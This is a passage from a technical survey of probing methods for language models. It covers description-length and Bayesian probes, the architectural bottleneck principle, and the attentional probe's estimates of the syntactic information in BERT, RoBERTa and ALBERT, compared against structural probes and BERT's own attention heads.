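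$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{representations})}$$

A probe that learns the pattern from few examples produces a short code. A second version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the standard probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). The online code gave a more sensible ordering, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Code lengths also ranked ELMo's layers consistently across five random seeds, whereas the ranking by accuracy changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes. In the variational code, the number of bits needed to encode the weights depends on a prior distribution that the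 researcher chooses. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that this is a weakness, because a different prior can favour a different probe.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues prefer to report accuracy and complexity together. They train many linear probes, each minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)})} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is the correct label, $h^{(i)}$ the representation, and $\lVert W \rVert_*$ the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix. Raising $\lambda$ gives simpler probes. A probe belongs to the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the area under the frontier, up to a fixed limit on complexity, summarises the representation. For probes of other kinds, they measure complexity by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

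Their results are a reason not to choose a probe by simplicity alone. The simplest probes did best on one-hot vectors, which give each word its own coordinate and contain nothing about context. The word's identity is the most useful single fact for tagging, and even a simple probe can easily read it from a one-hot vector. Taken literally, the result would mean that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT's representations. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks, and found a much wider gap in BERT's favour when the probe had to produce a full dependency parse.

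Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, count training examples instead. Their reader begins with a prior over its parameters and updates it on a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(R \to A \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(A \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(A \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

where each term is the cross-entropy of the reader's updated predictions. With the priors they use for probing, the measure is 0 before any examples. Under suitable conditions it approaches V-information as $N$ grows. In between, it can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a reader starts out believing that they match two times out of three. Seeing the first coin raises its average loss on the second from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits. The same happened with BERT when training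 data were very scarce, because probes on its long vectors overfitted and did worse than a guess from label frequencies.

All these measures are limited because they describe the effort needed by the researcher's probe rather than by a component of the network. An attention head is not penalised for the number of bits needed to describe its weights, and it does not learn grammar from a few thousand labelled sentences. Pimentel and colleagues object that none of this work considers how the network itself uses the information.

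### Probes that copy the component

The architectural bottleneck principle bases the probe's design on the network. Pimentel and colleagues write, "A probe should measure how much information a component of a model could use", so "a probe's architecture should mirror that component." The probe has the same form and size as the component but new weights, which the researcher trains on labels for the property of interest.

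A typical output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix and applies a softmax, so the principle gives a linear probe. With a list of 45 tags in place of the vocabulary, the same computation is the linear probe for parts of speech. The principle therefore leads to the same choice as Alain and Bengio's argument for the last layer, and it explains why their argument is weaker for earlier layers. A linear probe on layer 5 measures what the output layer could extract if it read layer 5 directly, with no layers in between.

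At the other extreme, if a component can express the true relation between representation and property, the principle gives the same answer as the maximum information principle. Treating all the remaining layers of a network as one component would come close to this case and have the same drawback.

The bottleneck principle also determines the probe's size. Hewitt and Liang tried different hidden widths, matrix ranks and penalties until they found a selective probe. Under the principle, these numbers come from the network instead, and a larger or smaller probe would measure a component the network does not have.

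### What the principle prescribes for each part of a layer

Pimentel and colleagues work out the case of an attention head's query-key path in detail. The same reasoning extends to the other parts of a layer, but these also require choosing how to turn the component's output into a prediction.

**Query-key path.** This path already produces probabilities, since the attention weights from a word sum to one. For a property that consists in picking out another word, such as the syntactic head, the probe can read $a_{ij}$ as the probability that word $i$ attaches to word $j$. The score behind each weight is

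$$\frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

which is a bilinear probe whose matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ has a rank of at most the head width. In BERT that means a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64 or less. The bilinear probe of Hewitt and Liang has nearly the same form, but they allowed it a rank of 1,000 by default. The query-key path has no natural output for a property such as part of speech, which does not select a position.

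**MLP block.** An MLP block reads one position at a time and returns a vector, so the probe needs a further matrix $U$ to convert that vector into scores for the labels:

$$q(A \mid x_i) = \text{softmax}\big(g(x_i W_1)\, W_2\, U\big)$$

Here $g$ is the block's own non-linear function, and $x_i$ is the vector after the attention block has updated it. If the vector has at least as many dimensions as there are labels, $W_2 U$ can be any matrix of its size, so the probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of the same width as the block's hidden layer (3,072 units in the smaller BERT).

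That is three times the width of the MLP that Hewitt and Liang found unselective, and about 300 times the width they chose for tagging. The two principles conflict here because they treat memorisation differently. For Hewitt and Liang, a probe that memorises a tag for each word distorts the measurement. Under the bottleneck principle, memorised tags count as part of what an MLP block could extract, provided the block could store them.

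**Value path.** A head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the vector at position $i$. To find out what this path could pass on, a researcher can keep the trained attention weights and train only the rest:

$$q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \text{softmax}\Big(\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\Big) W_V W_O\, U\Big)$$

Everything after the weighted average is linear, so this is a linear probe on a mixture of the input vectors. The rank of $W_V W_O U$ is at most the width of the value vectors, usually 64. That limit makes no difference for 45 tags, but it could matter for a property with thousands of values, such as the identity of a neighbouring word. A researcher could also retrain $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to measure the whole head.

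### A reversed ablation study

In an ablation study, researchers remove a component and measure how much worse the network performs. A large drop indicates that the component matters, but not what it contributes. Pimentel and colleagues describe their method as the reverse of ablation. They freeze the network up to the component, put a fresh copy in its place, and measure how well the copy can do a job they believe is important to the network.

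Ablation tests a component with its existing weights on the task the network performs, but it doesn't identify the component's role. With the bottleneck probe, the researcher chooses the role in advance, so the result depends on their guess about which role matters. For example, they might find that a head can parse, even though the network never needs to.

### What a component could learn and what training would find

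A probe is trained to find the best weights using labelled examples, such as sentences with their dependency trees, but a component inside a network gets its weights from training on the network's overall objective, such as predicting missing words. The component must also produce output that later layers can use. The best weights for extracting syntax might be far from any that such training would reach.

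Control tasks indicate how large this gap could be. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe followed the random attachment rules with 82.4% accuracy. The figure does not transfer directly, because the probe had far more freedom than a head of width 64 and ELMo has no attention heads. But it shows that a function of this general form can learn rules that are of no use to a language model. A measure of what a component could extract would also count information about such rules.

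Another difficulty is that a probe uses all 64 of a head's dimensions for one property, while a trained head may have to use them for several purposes. If one set of weights extracts syntax and another extracts coreference (which words refer to the same thing), there may be no single set that achieves both scores.

Pimentel and colleagues reply that they claim to measure only an upper bound on the information the network uses. This reply is sound, but it means that low scores are much more informative than high ones. If a head could extract at most 2 bits about a property, the network cannot be using it to obtain more than that, whereas a head that could extract 28 bits might be obtaining any amount from 0 to 28.

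Even low scores need two qualifications. The training shortfall can put the measured score below the true bound. The bound also covers only a single head, and all the heads in a layer could together extract more than any one of them.

### Two probes judged by their predictions

A probe can resemble a component for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck principle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their starting points was an attention probe, which passes the vector of each token through a small MLP to get $y_j$ and then computes

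$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}$$

The probe takes its softmax weighting from attention but differs from a head in Gemini. Each $q_h$ is a fixed vector, whereas a real head computes a new query for every token. The value vector $v_h$ produces only a single number for each token, and the MLP in front has no counterpart inside a head.

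Kramár and colleagues found that the softmax weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs. It can also dilute a real signal. If one harmful token has a query score 5 points above all the others, it receives 60% of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a prompt of 10,000. Their MultiMax probe therefore drops the weights when it runs and takes the highest value for each head:

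$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

They chose among designs by a weighted combination of false positives and false negatives, and used an automated search to find new designs. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Making the probe's architecture less like a real head's made it a better detector. This isn't evidence against the bottleneck principle, because a detector doesn't have to share the limits of the network it reads.

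Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, tested a readout tied closely to the architecture of predictive coding networks, in which each layer also predicts the activity of the layer below. The network's energy is the sum of these prediction errors and a classification loss at the output. To measure confidence in an image's label, the probe fixes the output to each of the ten possible classes in turn, lets the lower layers settle, and records the energy. A large gap between the two lowest energies counts as high confidence. Since the energy involves every layer, it seemed likely to contain more information than the softmax margin, which is the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

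Cacioli argues that it mostly does not. For class $k$, the energy is approximately

$$E_k(x) \approx \log \frac{1}{\text{softmax}(z)_k} + R_k(x) + C(x)$$

where $z$ is the network's ordinary output. $C(x)$ is the same for every class and cancels when the probe compares two of them. The remainder $R_k(x)$ comes from predictions in the lower layers, and training does nothing to make it track whether an answer is correct. The derivation relies on the lower layers barely moving as they settle, which Cacioli confirmed: the energy fell by only 0.08%. It also assumes that the upper layers' prediction errors behave like class probabilities, which he tested only indirectly.

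After 25 rounds of training on small colour photographs, the energy probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.871 for the softmax margin. On an ordinary network with an added decoder, the figures were 0.767 and 0.777. The probe scored below softmax in every comparison. All the results come from one random seed, a network with 2.1 million parameters and 1,280 test images. Cacioli presents the formula as an approximation, not a formal limit.

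The energy probe has no trained parameters of its own, so it does not measure what a component could extract with weights chosen for that purpose. Although the probe follows the network's structure, it recovered a signal already available at the output, with some noise added. This is evidence against inferring from the bottleneck principle that a readout must reveal something new because it follows the network's structure.

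## Controlled experiments: probes built as attention heads

The attentional probe of Pimentel and colleagues applies the bottleneck principle to the query-key path of an attention head to predict unlabelled dependency trees. Earlier syntax probes used one matrix where a head uses two, and the attentional probe's design draws on several of them.

### The structural probe and its successors

In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" and "was" are one link apart. "Store" and "was" are four links apart, although they are neighbours in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a matrix $B$ so that squared distances between transformed vectors would match these counts:

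$$\lVert x_i B - x_j B \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between } i \text{ and } j$$

The probe then connects the words with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so a second matrix estimates each word's depth in the tree, and in each linked pair the deeper word depends on the other. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the predicted tree contains.

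Hewitt and Manning found matrices that worked for ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baseline representations. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt cautions that the probe can show whether a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model has learned syntax.

The structural probe learns from every pair of words, including pairs with no direct link. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the same matrix but changed the training objective. The new objective compares the total predicted distance along the true tree with the total along the minimum spanning tree. Their parser therefore has to learn which words are linked, but not how far apart unlinked words are.

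Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe was better in all nine at ranking pairs of words by distance. That advantage vanished when the researchers converted each prediction into a tree and measured distances along it; the parser then led by an average of 0.0006. Each method did best on the measure closest to its own training objective, so the choice of objective affects how much syntax a representation appears to encode.

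White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the structural probe's training objective and changed the distance instead. They replaced the squared distance with $2 - 2k(x_i, x_j)$, where

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i B - x_j B\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The matrix has the same number of weights as before. UUAS rose in all six languages tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. Two other non-linear kernels did not give consistent gains, so non-linearity alone does not explain the improvement.

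White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles attention. If the transformed vectors $u = x_iB$ and $v = x_jB$ both have length 1, then $\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$, and

$$k(x_i, x_j) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{\,u\cdot v/\sigma^2}$$

The first factor is the same for every pair. When $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_h}$, the second factor is the unnormalised attention weight of a head whose query and key matrices are both $B$.

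This derivation depends on an equal-length condition that the probe does not enforce. White and colleagues also used the output of BERT's last layer, which does not feed into any attention head. They argue that each layer adds only a small update to the vectors, so the last layer should resemble the earlier ones.

Another explanation is at least as plausible. The RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which suits UUAS because it counts only directly linked words. White and colleagues mention this effect. Their RBF probe ranked distances best in only two of the six languages. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had obtained a larger gain in English without any kernel, by changing the loss in a similar direction. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found that an RBF probe outperformed a linear one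 on BERT, but either explanation could explain that result.

### From attention weights to a probability for each tree

The attentional probe takes the frozen vectors of one layer and applies new query and key matrices, each of width 64. These produce a weight $a_{ij}$ for every pair of words, as in an attention head. The probe treats $a_{ij}$ as the strength of the link from word $i$ to word $j$.

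A tree must also attach one word to the artificial root, which has no token in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues add a vector for the root and initialise it to zeros. While this vector is zero, every word scores 0 for attaching to the root, whatever values the matrices have. One word can still be a better root than another, because words differ in their scores for attaching to other words.

The probability of a tree $T$ is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

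$$q(T \mid x) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in T} a_{ij}}{\sum_{T'} \prod_{(i,j)\in T'} a_{ij}}$$

Each choice of the two matrices gives one such function, and together these functions form the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the average of $\log_2(1/q)$ for the correct trees.

The numerator is easy to compute, but the denominator has too many terms to add one by one. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ possible trees with a single word attached to the root. For 15 words, the average sentence length in the English data, that is $15^{14}$, or about 29 quadrillion. If all these trees were equally likely, identifying the correct one would take 54.7 bits.

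The matrix-tree theorem, which goes back to Gustav Kirchhoff, replaces this sum with a single determinant. Koo, Globerson and colleagues (2007), in *Structured Prediction Models via the Matrix-Tree Theorem*, adapted it for dependency parsing. Their method uses a matrix $M$ with one row and one column per word:

- For two different words $i$ and $j$, the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $-a_{ij}$.
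- The diagonal entry in column $i$ is the total weight with which word $i$ attaches to all the other words.
- The root weights $a_{10}, a_{20}, \dots, a_{n0}$ then replace the first row.

The determinant of $M$ equals the sum over all trees. Computing it takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, or thousands for 15 words.

The inverse of $M$ gives the probe's probability for each link. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for a link's score is that link's probability, minus 1 if the link belongs to the correct tree. Training therefore raises the scores of correct links with low probability and lowers those of wrong links with high probability.

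### A two-word sentence

"Dogs bark" has two possible trees. In the correct one, "dogs" attaches to "bark" and "bark" attaches to the root. In the other, "bark" attaches to "dogs" and "dogs" attaches to the root. Suppose the probe produces these scores, with 0 for the root, and converts each row into weights with a softmax:

| Word | Score: root | Score: dogs | Score: bark | Weight: root | Weight: dogs | Weight: bark |
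|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| bark | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The correct tree has a product of 0.67 × 0.42 = 0.281, and the wrong tree has 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.014. The matrix-tree method gives the same total:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.42 \\ -0.67 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} = 0.09 \times 0.16 + 0.42 \times 0.67 \approx 0.295$$

The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.281 / 0.295 = 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.07 bits. Without any information, the two trees would be equally likely and the loss would be 1 bit.

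The softmax does not change this result. Every tree contains exactly one outgoing link per word, so each row's softmax denominator appears once in every product and cancels. The exponentials of the raw scores therefore give the same probability, $e^{2} / (e^{2} + e^{-1}) = 0.95$. A word's weight on itself also has no effect, because no tree uses it.

### The three reference values

To calculate V-information from the probe's loss, Pimentel and colleagues also need the loss the probe would have without the representations. They estimate it by retraining the probe with vectors that encode only each word's position in the sentence. This probe can learn that words often attach to a neighbour, but the only information it has about a particular sentence is its length.

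The method fits Xu and colleagues' definition only approximately. Their condition of optional ignorance requires that the probe be able to ignore the sentence and still make the position-only guess. A head with all its matrices set to zero ignores its input, but it gives every link the same weight. To do as well as the position-only probe, a head has to read each word's position from the representations. BERT adds position information to its input vectors, so a head can probably do this reasonably well. In a network without accessible position information, the estimate could be negative.

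As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues train the same probe with one matrix for both queries and keys, and call the result structural V-information. The name refers to Hewitt and Manning's probe, but the baseline uses dot products instead of distances and trains on whole trees. It is closer to a combination of White and colleagues' kernel and Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser.

A single matrix makes the score of "dogs" for "chase" equal to the score of "chase" for "dogs", so only the root can determine which way a link points. It also restricts which words can match. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns should match the verb but not each other. If all three transformed vectors have length 1 and each noun has a dot product of 0.9 with the verb, the dot product of the two nouns is at least 0.62. A head with two matrices avoids this problem because a noun's query can match the verb's key while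 the noun's key points in another direction.

The upper reference value is the mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues estimated with a stronger parser. This parser passes each vector through neural networks before comparing pairs, with separate networks for the dependent and its syntactic head. They trained 50 versions with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and used the best estimate in each language.

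### What the probe extracted

Pimentel and colleagues took their trees from Universal Dependencies treebanks in English, Basque, Turkish and Tamil. They probed multilingual BERT in all four languages. In English, they also probed RoBERTa and ALBERT (two later variants of BERT) and an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. All three pretrained models have attention heads of width 64. These models are now mostly of historical interest, since today's leading language models are far larger and generate text from left to right.

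The table gives the results for the best layer of each model in English:

| Model | Best layer | V-information (bits) | Estimated mutual information (bits) | V-coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |

A gain of 28 bits means that, on a geometric average, the probe gave the correct tree about 270 million times the probability that the position-only guess did. The gain peaked in the middle layers of all three models.

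The best structural baseline in English recovered about 23 bits. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that earlier probes underestimated the syntax available to attention because they were too constrained. The comparison supports this, although the baseline has half as many weights as the attentional probe (49,152 versus 98,304 for a 768-dimensional model). Testing a baseline with a single matrix of width 128, which would have as many weights as the attentional probe, would have shown how much of the 5-bit difference comes from symmetry and how much from size.

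The probe extracted much less from the untrained transformer. It had the same architecture and learned from the same labelled trees in both cases, so learning to parse from those trees cannot alone explain the high scores on the pretrained network. The gap need not reflect a difference in content, since untrained networks can also preserve the whole sentence. Pretraining arranged the information in a form that a pair of narrow matrices can extract.

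In the other three languages, the probe also extracted most of the estimated information. The estimated total was close to 31 bits in Basque and Tamil, as in English, but only about 15 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues suspect the Turkish total is lower because the Turkish sentences are the shortest, averaging 10 words.

A count of possible trees supports this explanation in part:

| Language | Average length (words) | Bits if all trees were equally likely | Estimated information (bits) |
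|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 10 | 29.9 | about 15 |
| Basque | 13 | 44.4 | about 31 |
| English | 15 | 54.7 | 31.2 |
| Tamil | 17 | 65.4 | about 31 |

Turkish has roughly half the estimated information of English and half the bits in the third column. But Basque, Tamil and English have about the same estimated information despite clear differences in length, so length can't be the only factor. The position-only guess may work better in some languages than others, and the amount and consistency of annotated data may also matter. Bits per sentence are therefore a poor basis for comparing languages, and the V-coefficient is a better one.

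### Differences between the probe and a real head

The claim that an attention head could extract 28.0 bits depends on the probe being equivalent to a head. The probe's two matrices are equivalent to a head's, but the probe also converts weights into trees, and a transformer has no corresponding step. A head calculates the attention weights for each word separately, so it cannot compare whole trees or rule out a loop in which "dogs" attaches to "bark" and "bark" to "dogs".

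In the two-word example, normalising over trees reduces the total loss from 1.83 bits to 0.07. Without this step, each row of weights is read directly as a prediction of the word's syntactic head. The correct answer has a weight of 0.67 for "dogs", a loss of 0.59 bits, and 0.42 for "bark", a loss of 1.24 bits. If both words gave 99% of their weight to themselves and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the tree's probability would still be 0.95, even though a real attention head with those weights would copy almost nothing from one word to the other.

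The normalisation does not necessarily account for most of the 28.0 bits. A probe trained to predict each syntactic head from its row alone would learn to move weight off the word itself and onto the right answer. Training such a probe on the same data would be a simple way to measure how much information remains, but Pimentel and colleagues report only the version with tree normalisation. Their figure is best read as the information about the tree in a head's query-key scores, which may be more than its attention weights can pass on through the value path.

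The inputs also differ slightly, since the probe takes one vector per word, plus the root, while a head in BERT takes tokens and so divides its weight among the pieces of a long word and the special markers at the start and end of the text.

The probe also copies only one head, whereas each layer of the smaller BERT has 12. If the estimate of 31.2 bits is right, this matters little for the English BERT result, because all the heads of a layer together could extract at most 3.2 bits more than the single probe did. The gap is much wider for the untrained transformer, where several heads, each responsible for a few grammatical relations, might extract considerably more than one head does.

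*Syntax-semantics interface* (2023), a mathematical treatment of syntax, applies a similar idea to single relations. It calls a syntactic relation attention-detectable if some query and key maps pick it out, exactly or approximately, relative to a given corpus. Each relation can have its own pair of maps, whereas the attentional probe has to use one pair for all relations, including subjects, objects and modifiers. A relation could therefore be attention-detectable even if the probe detects it poorly.

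### How certain the total is

The V-coefficients are calculated by dividing by 31.2 bits, so any error in that figure affects them too. The figure is the difference between two losses, one for the stronger parser with position vectors and one for the parser with BERT-type representations. Either loss can be too high, because neither parser is perfect. As with V-information, the estimate falls if the loss with representations is too high and rises if the loss with position vectors is too high, so overall it could be too low or too high.

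The total seems more likely to be an underestimate if modern parsers can do better than this one, because there is little uncertainty about a sentence's annotated tree unless the sentence is ambiguous or the annotators were inconsistent. If a better parser raised the total by 3 bits, to 34.2, BERT's V-coefficient would fall from 90% to 82%. The three models would rank the same, since they share a denominator.

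The probe's estimate of 28.0 bits has similar errors, including the training shortfall described earlier, and its position-only loss comes from a different family than the parser's. The 90% is therefore only a rough share, but it supports the weaker conclusion that a single pair of 64-dimensional matrices recovers most of what a much more powerful parser recovers.

### One kind of grammar

All the figures describe trees in the Universal Dependencies scheme, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that another formalism could change them. Linguists disagree, for instance, about how prepositions attach. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", "cabinet" depends on "keys" and "to" depends on "cabinet" under Universal Dependencies, while under the older Stanford scheme "to" depends on "keys" and "cabinet" depends on "to".

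The choice of annotation scheme affects how far apart linked words are. In the Universal Dependencies tree, "cabinet" is three words away from the word it depends on. In the Stanford tree it is two words away, and "to" is next to its syntactic head. Probes are less accurate on longer links, so a probe might extract more of one tree than of the other from the same representations. Neither result would measure how much syntax is in the model, because both trees are linguists' annotations and the model might represent grammar in a way that matches neither.

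### What an average can hide

The V-information is an average over sentences, and most links in those sentences are short. More recent studies have examined where structural probes fail. They identify cases in which a high average may be misleading, although they do not measure what an attention head could extract.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They trained the probes on the same English treebank as Pimentel and colleagues and tested them on held-out sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones. Accuracy was lower when the two words in a link were farther apart and when the link was deeper in the tree. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

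A single prepositional phrase also caused errors. In sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, the probe tended to connect the verb to the nearby noun as well as to its real subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes: the training data consist largely of links between neighbouring words, the model may encode syntax non-linearly, or the model may represent these sentences poorly. Only the last would be a fact about what the model contains. The attentional probe learned from the same kind of data and could have the same bias towards neighbours, so reporting its V-information separately for short and long links would be useful.

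*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for 42 grammatical relations, using structural probes of width 64 on five models, two of which generate text from left to right (GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B). For BERT, three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between the words on a logarithmic scale, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the syntactic heads. The diversity measure is a form of entropy that counts words with similar meanings as partly the same. Results were similar across all five models.

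Determiners and auxiliaries attach to a fairly predictable set of words, while the verbs that head subordinate clauses vary widely. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that such diversity makes a relation harder for attention, which has to point to syntactic heads in many different directions. An attention head of width 64 has to fit all those directions into 64 dimensions, so the conjecture is consistent with the bottleneck view, but their probes compare distances and do not test the conjecture directly.

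It also remains unclear how much the probes rely on words rather than grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) compared the structural probe with the perceptron parser on Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this work as evidence that probe performance does not carry over to such sentences. But in their own experiments, a word's surprisal (how improbable it is under the model) had little effect on accuracy, and they suggest that probes should work well on nonsensical sentences.

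These findings are compatible because unexpected words are still real words with familiar vectors, unlike invented words. If the attentional probe also depends on familiar words, some of its 28.0 bits come from knowing which words usually go together. That information is still available to a head, so it counts under the bottleneck principle, but the 28.0 bits would not all be abstract grammar.

### Repeats and extensions since 2022

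The study was published at a conference under a different title, *Attentional Probe* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022). There appears to be no published repeat of its design since 2023, either on a decoder-only model (one that generates text from left to right) or on another component such as an MLP block. A limited search of preprints found none. The results therefore rest on one study of three pretrained models. An exact repeat may be difficult because the accompanying repository, rycolab's *attentional-probe*, lists its code as "coming up soon".

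Decoder-only models would require a different way of reading trees, because their attention heads cannot give weight to later words. In "small dogs chase cats", "cats" is the only dependent that could attend to its syntactic head, since "small" and "dogs" both depend on later words. A probe that respects this limit could use the later word's attention to the earlier one to score a link in either direction, but one set of attention weights would not indicate which word depends on the other. The probe would need a second attention head or some other signal for the direction.

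*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) notes that most parse probes are unsuitable for autoregressive models and for incomplete sentences. Its probe feeds the vectors of two words into a small MLP, which predicts whether the first word depends on the second, the second depends on the first, or they are not linked. For sentences with a temporary ambiguity, the probe always gave some probability to both valid readings. This is useful evidence about what the vectors contain, but it does not show what an attention head could extract, because no component of the model has the form of this probe.

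The closest evidence from a large set of newer models is *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which compared syntax probe results on 32 open-weight transformers with the models' performance on targeted tests of English grammar. The probe results did not predict which models would do well on the tests. The study did not use the attentional probe, which is closer to the architecture and might predict behaviour better. Until someone tries it, there is no evidence that models whose heads could extract more syntax also handle grammar better.

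## Observation: what trained attention heads compute

The attentional probe's matrices are trained to recover dependency trees, so its results don't describe the matrices BERT learned in its original training. To see what BERT's own heads compute, researchers run sentences through the model and record the attention weights, without retraining anything.

### BERT's heads scored as parsers

Pimentel and colleagues applied the tree formula they used for the probe to the attention weights of BERT's pretrained heads, and measured the attachment scores of the resulting trees. They compared these scores with those of the trained probe, the best head in each layer of an untrained BERT, and two trivial parsers. A right-branching parser attaches every word to the next one, and a left-branching parser attaches it to the previous one. No pretrained head came close to the probe in English, Basque, Turkish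 or Tamil.

Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT has 8 attention heads, but the base-sized models they used have 12 in each of 12 layers, or 144 in total. Their charts also rank the heads in each layer from 1 to 8, so they may leave out four heads per layer, possibly including better ones. Other researchers have scored all 144 heads of the English BERT, and their results make it unlikely that the charts omit a head that parses well.

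The heads were also at a disadvantage because a pretrained head has no root to attend to. Pimentel and colleagues set the root's value to zero for every word, so the head has no direct way to mark the main verb as the root. This value is presumably the score before the softmax, since a weight of zero would give every tree a product of zero. The disadvantage probably matters little, because a study that gave its parser the correct root also found no head that could parse whole sentences.

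### Heads that track one relation

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) examined the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 attention heads each. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had already examined the 144 heads of the base BERT model. Both papers tested each attention head by treating the word with the highest attention weight as its prediction, leaving out the special markers at the start and end of the text.

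On whole sentences, the best of the 144 heads attached 34.5% of words correctly, compared with 26.3% for a right-branching parser. Some heads did far better on single relations. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation. The baselines always choose the word at the fixed distance that works best, such as the next word.

| Relation | Example | Clark and colleagues: best head | Baseline | Htut and colleagues: best head | Baseline |
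|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* dogs | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | chase *cats* | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Auxiliary | *have* chased | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | *small* dogs | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject | *dogs* chase | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb | *quickly* chase | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The two studies used different treebanks, and Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link, so small differences between their results mean little. Both found large gains for determiners and objects and small ones for adjectives and adverbs. For noun compounds, Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for the baseline.

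Picking the best of several hundred heads raises the score, but not by enough to explain results like these. When Htut and colleagues made the same selection in an untrained BERT, the best head for direct objects scored only 12.9%.

A head that specialises in one relation will score poorly on whole trees. If a head finds every direct object's verb, and a 15-word sentence has one direct object, the head is certain to get only that word right, or 7%, and any other correct links are accidental. Clark and colleagues observed that in the head that tracks direct objects, most words other than nouns attend to [SEP], a marker BERT places at the end of each text. A dependency tree has no place for this marker, so a parser has to use the small weights left over for real words, which may not meaningfully favour any of them.

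Heads can also follow a consistent pattern that differs from the annotation. In a phrase such as "the dog's tail", one head links the 's to "tail", while the treebank links "dog" to "tail". Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct when they reported 80.5% accuracy for possessives.

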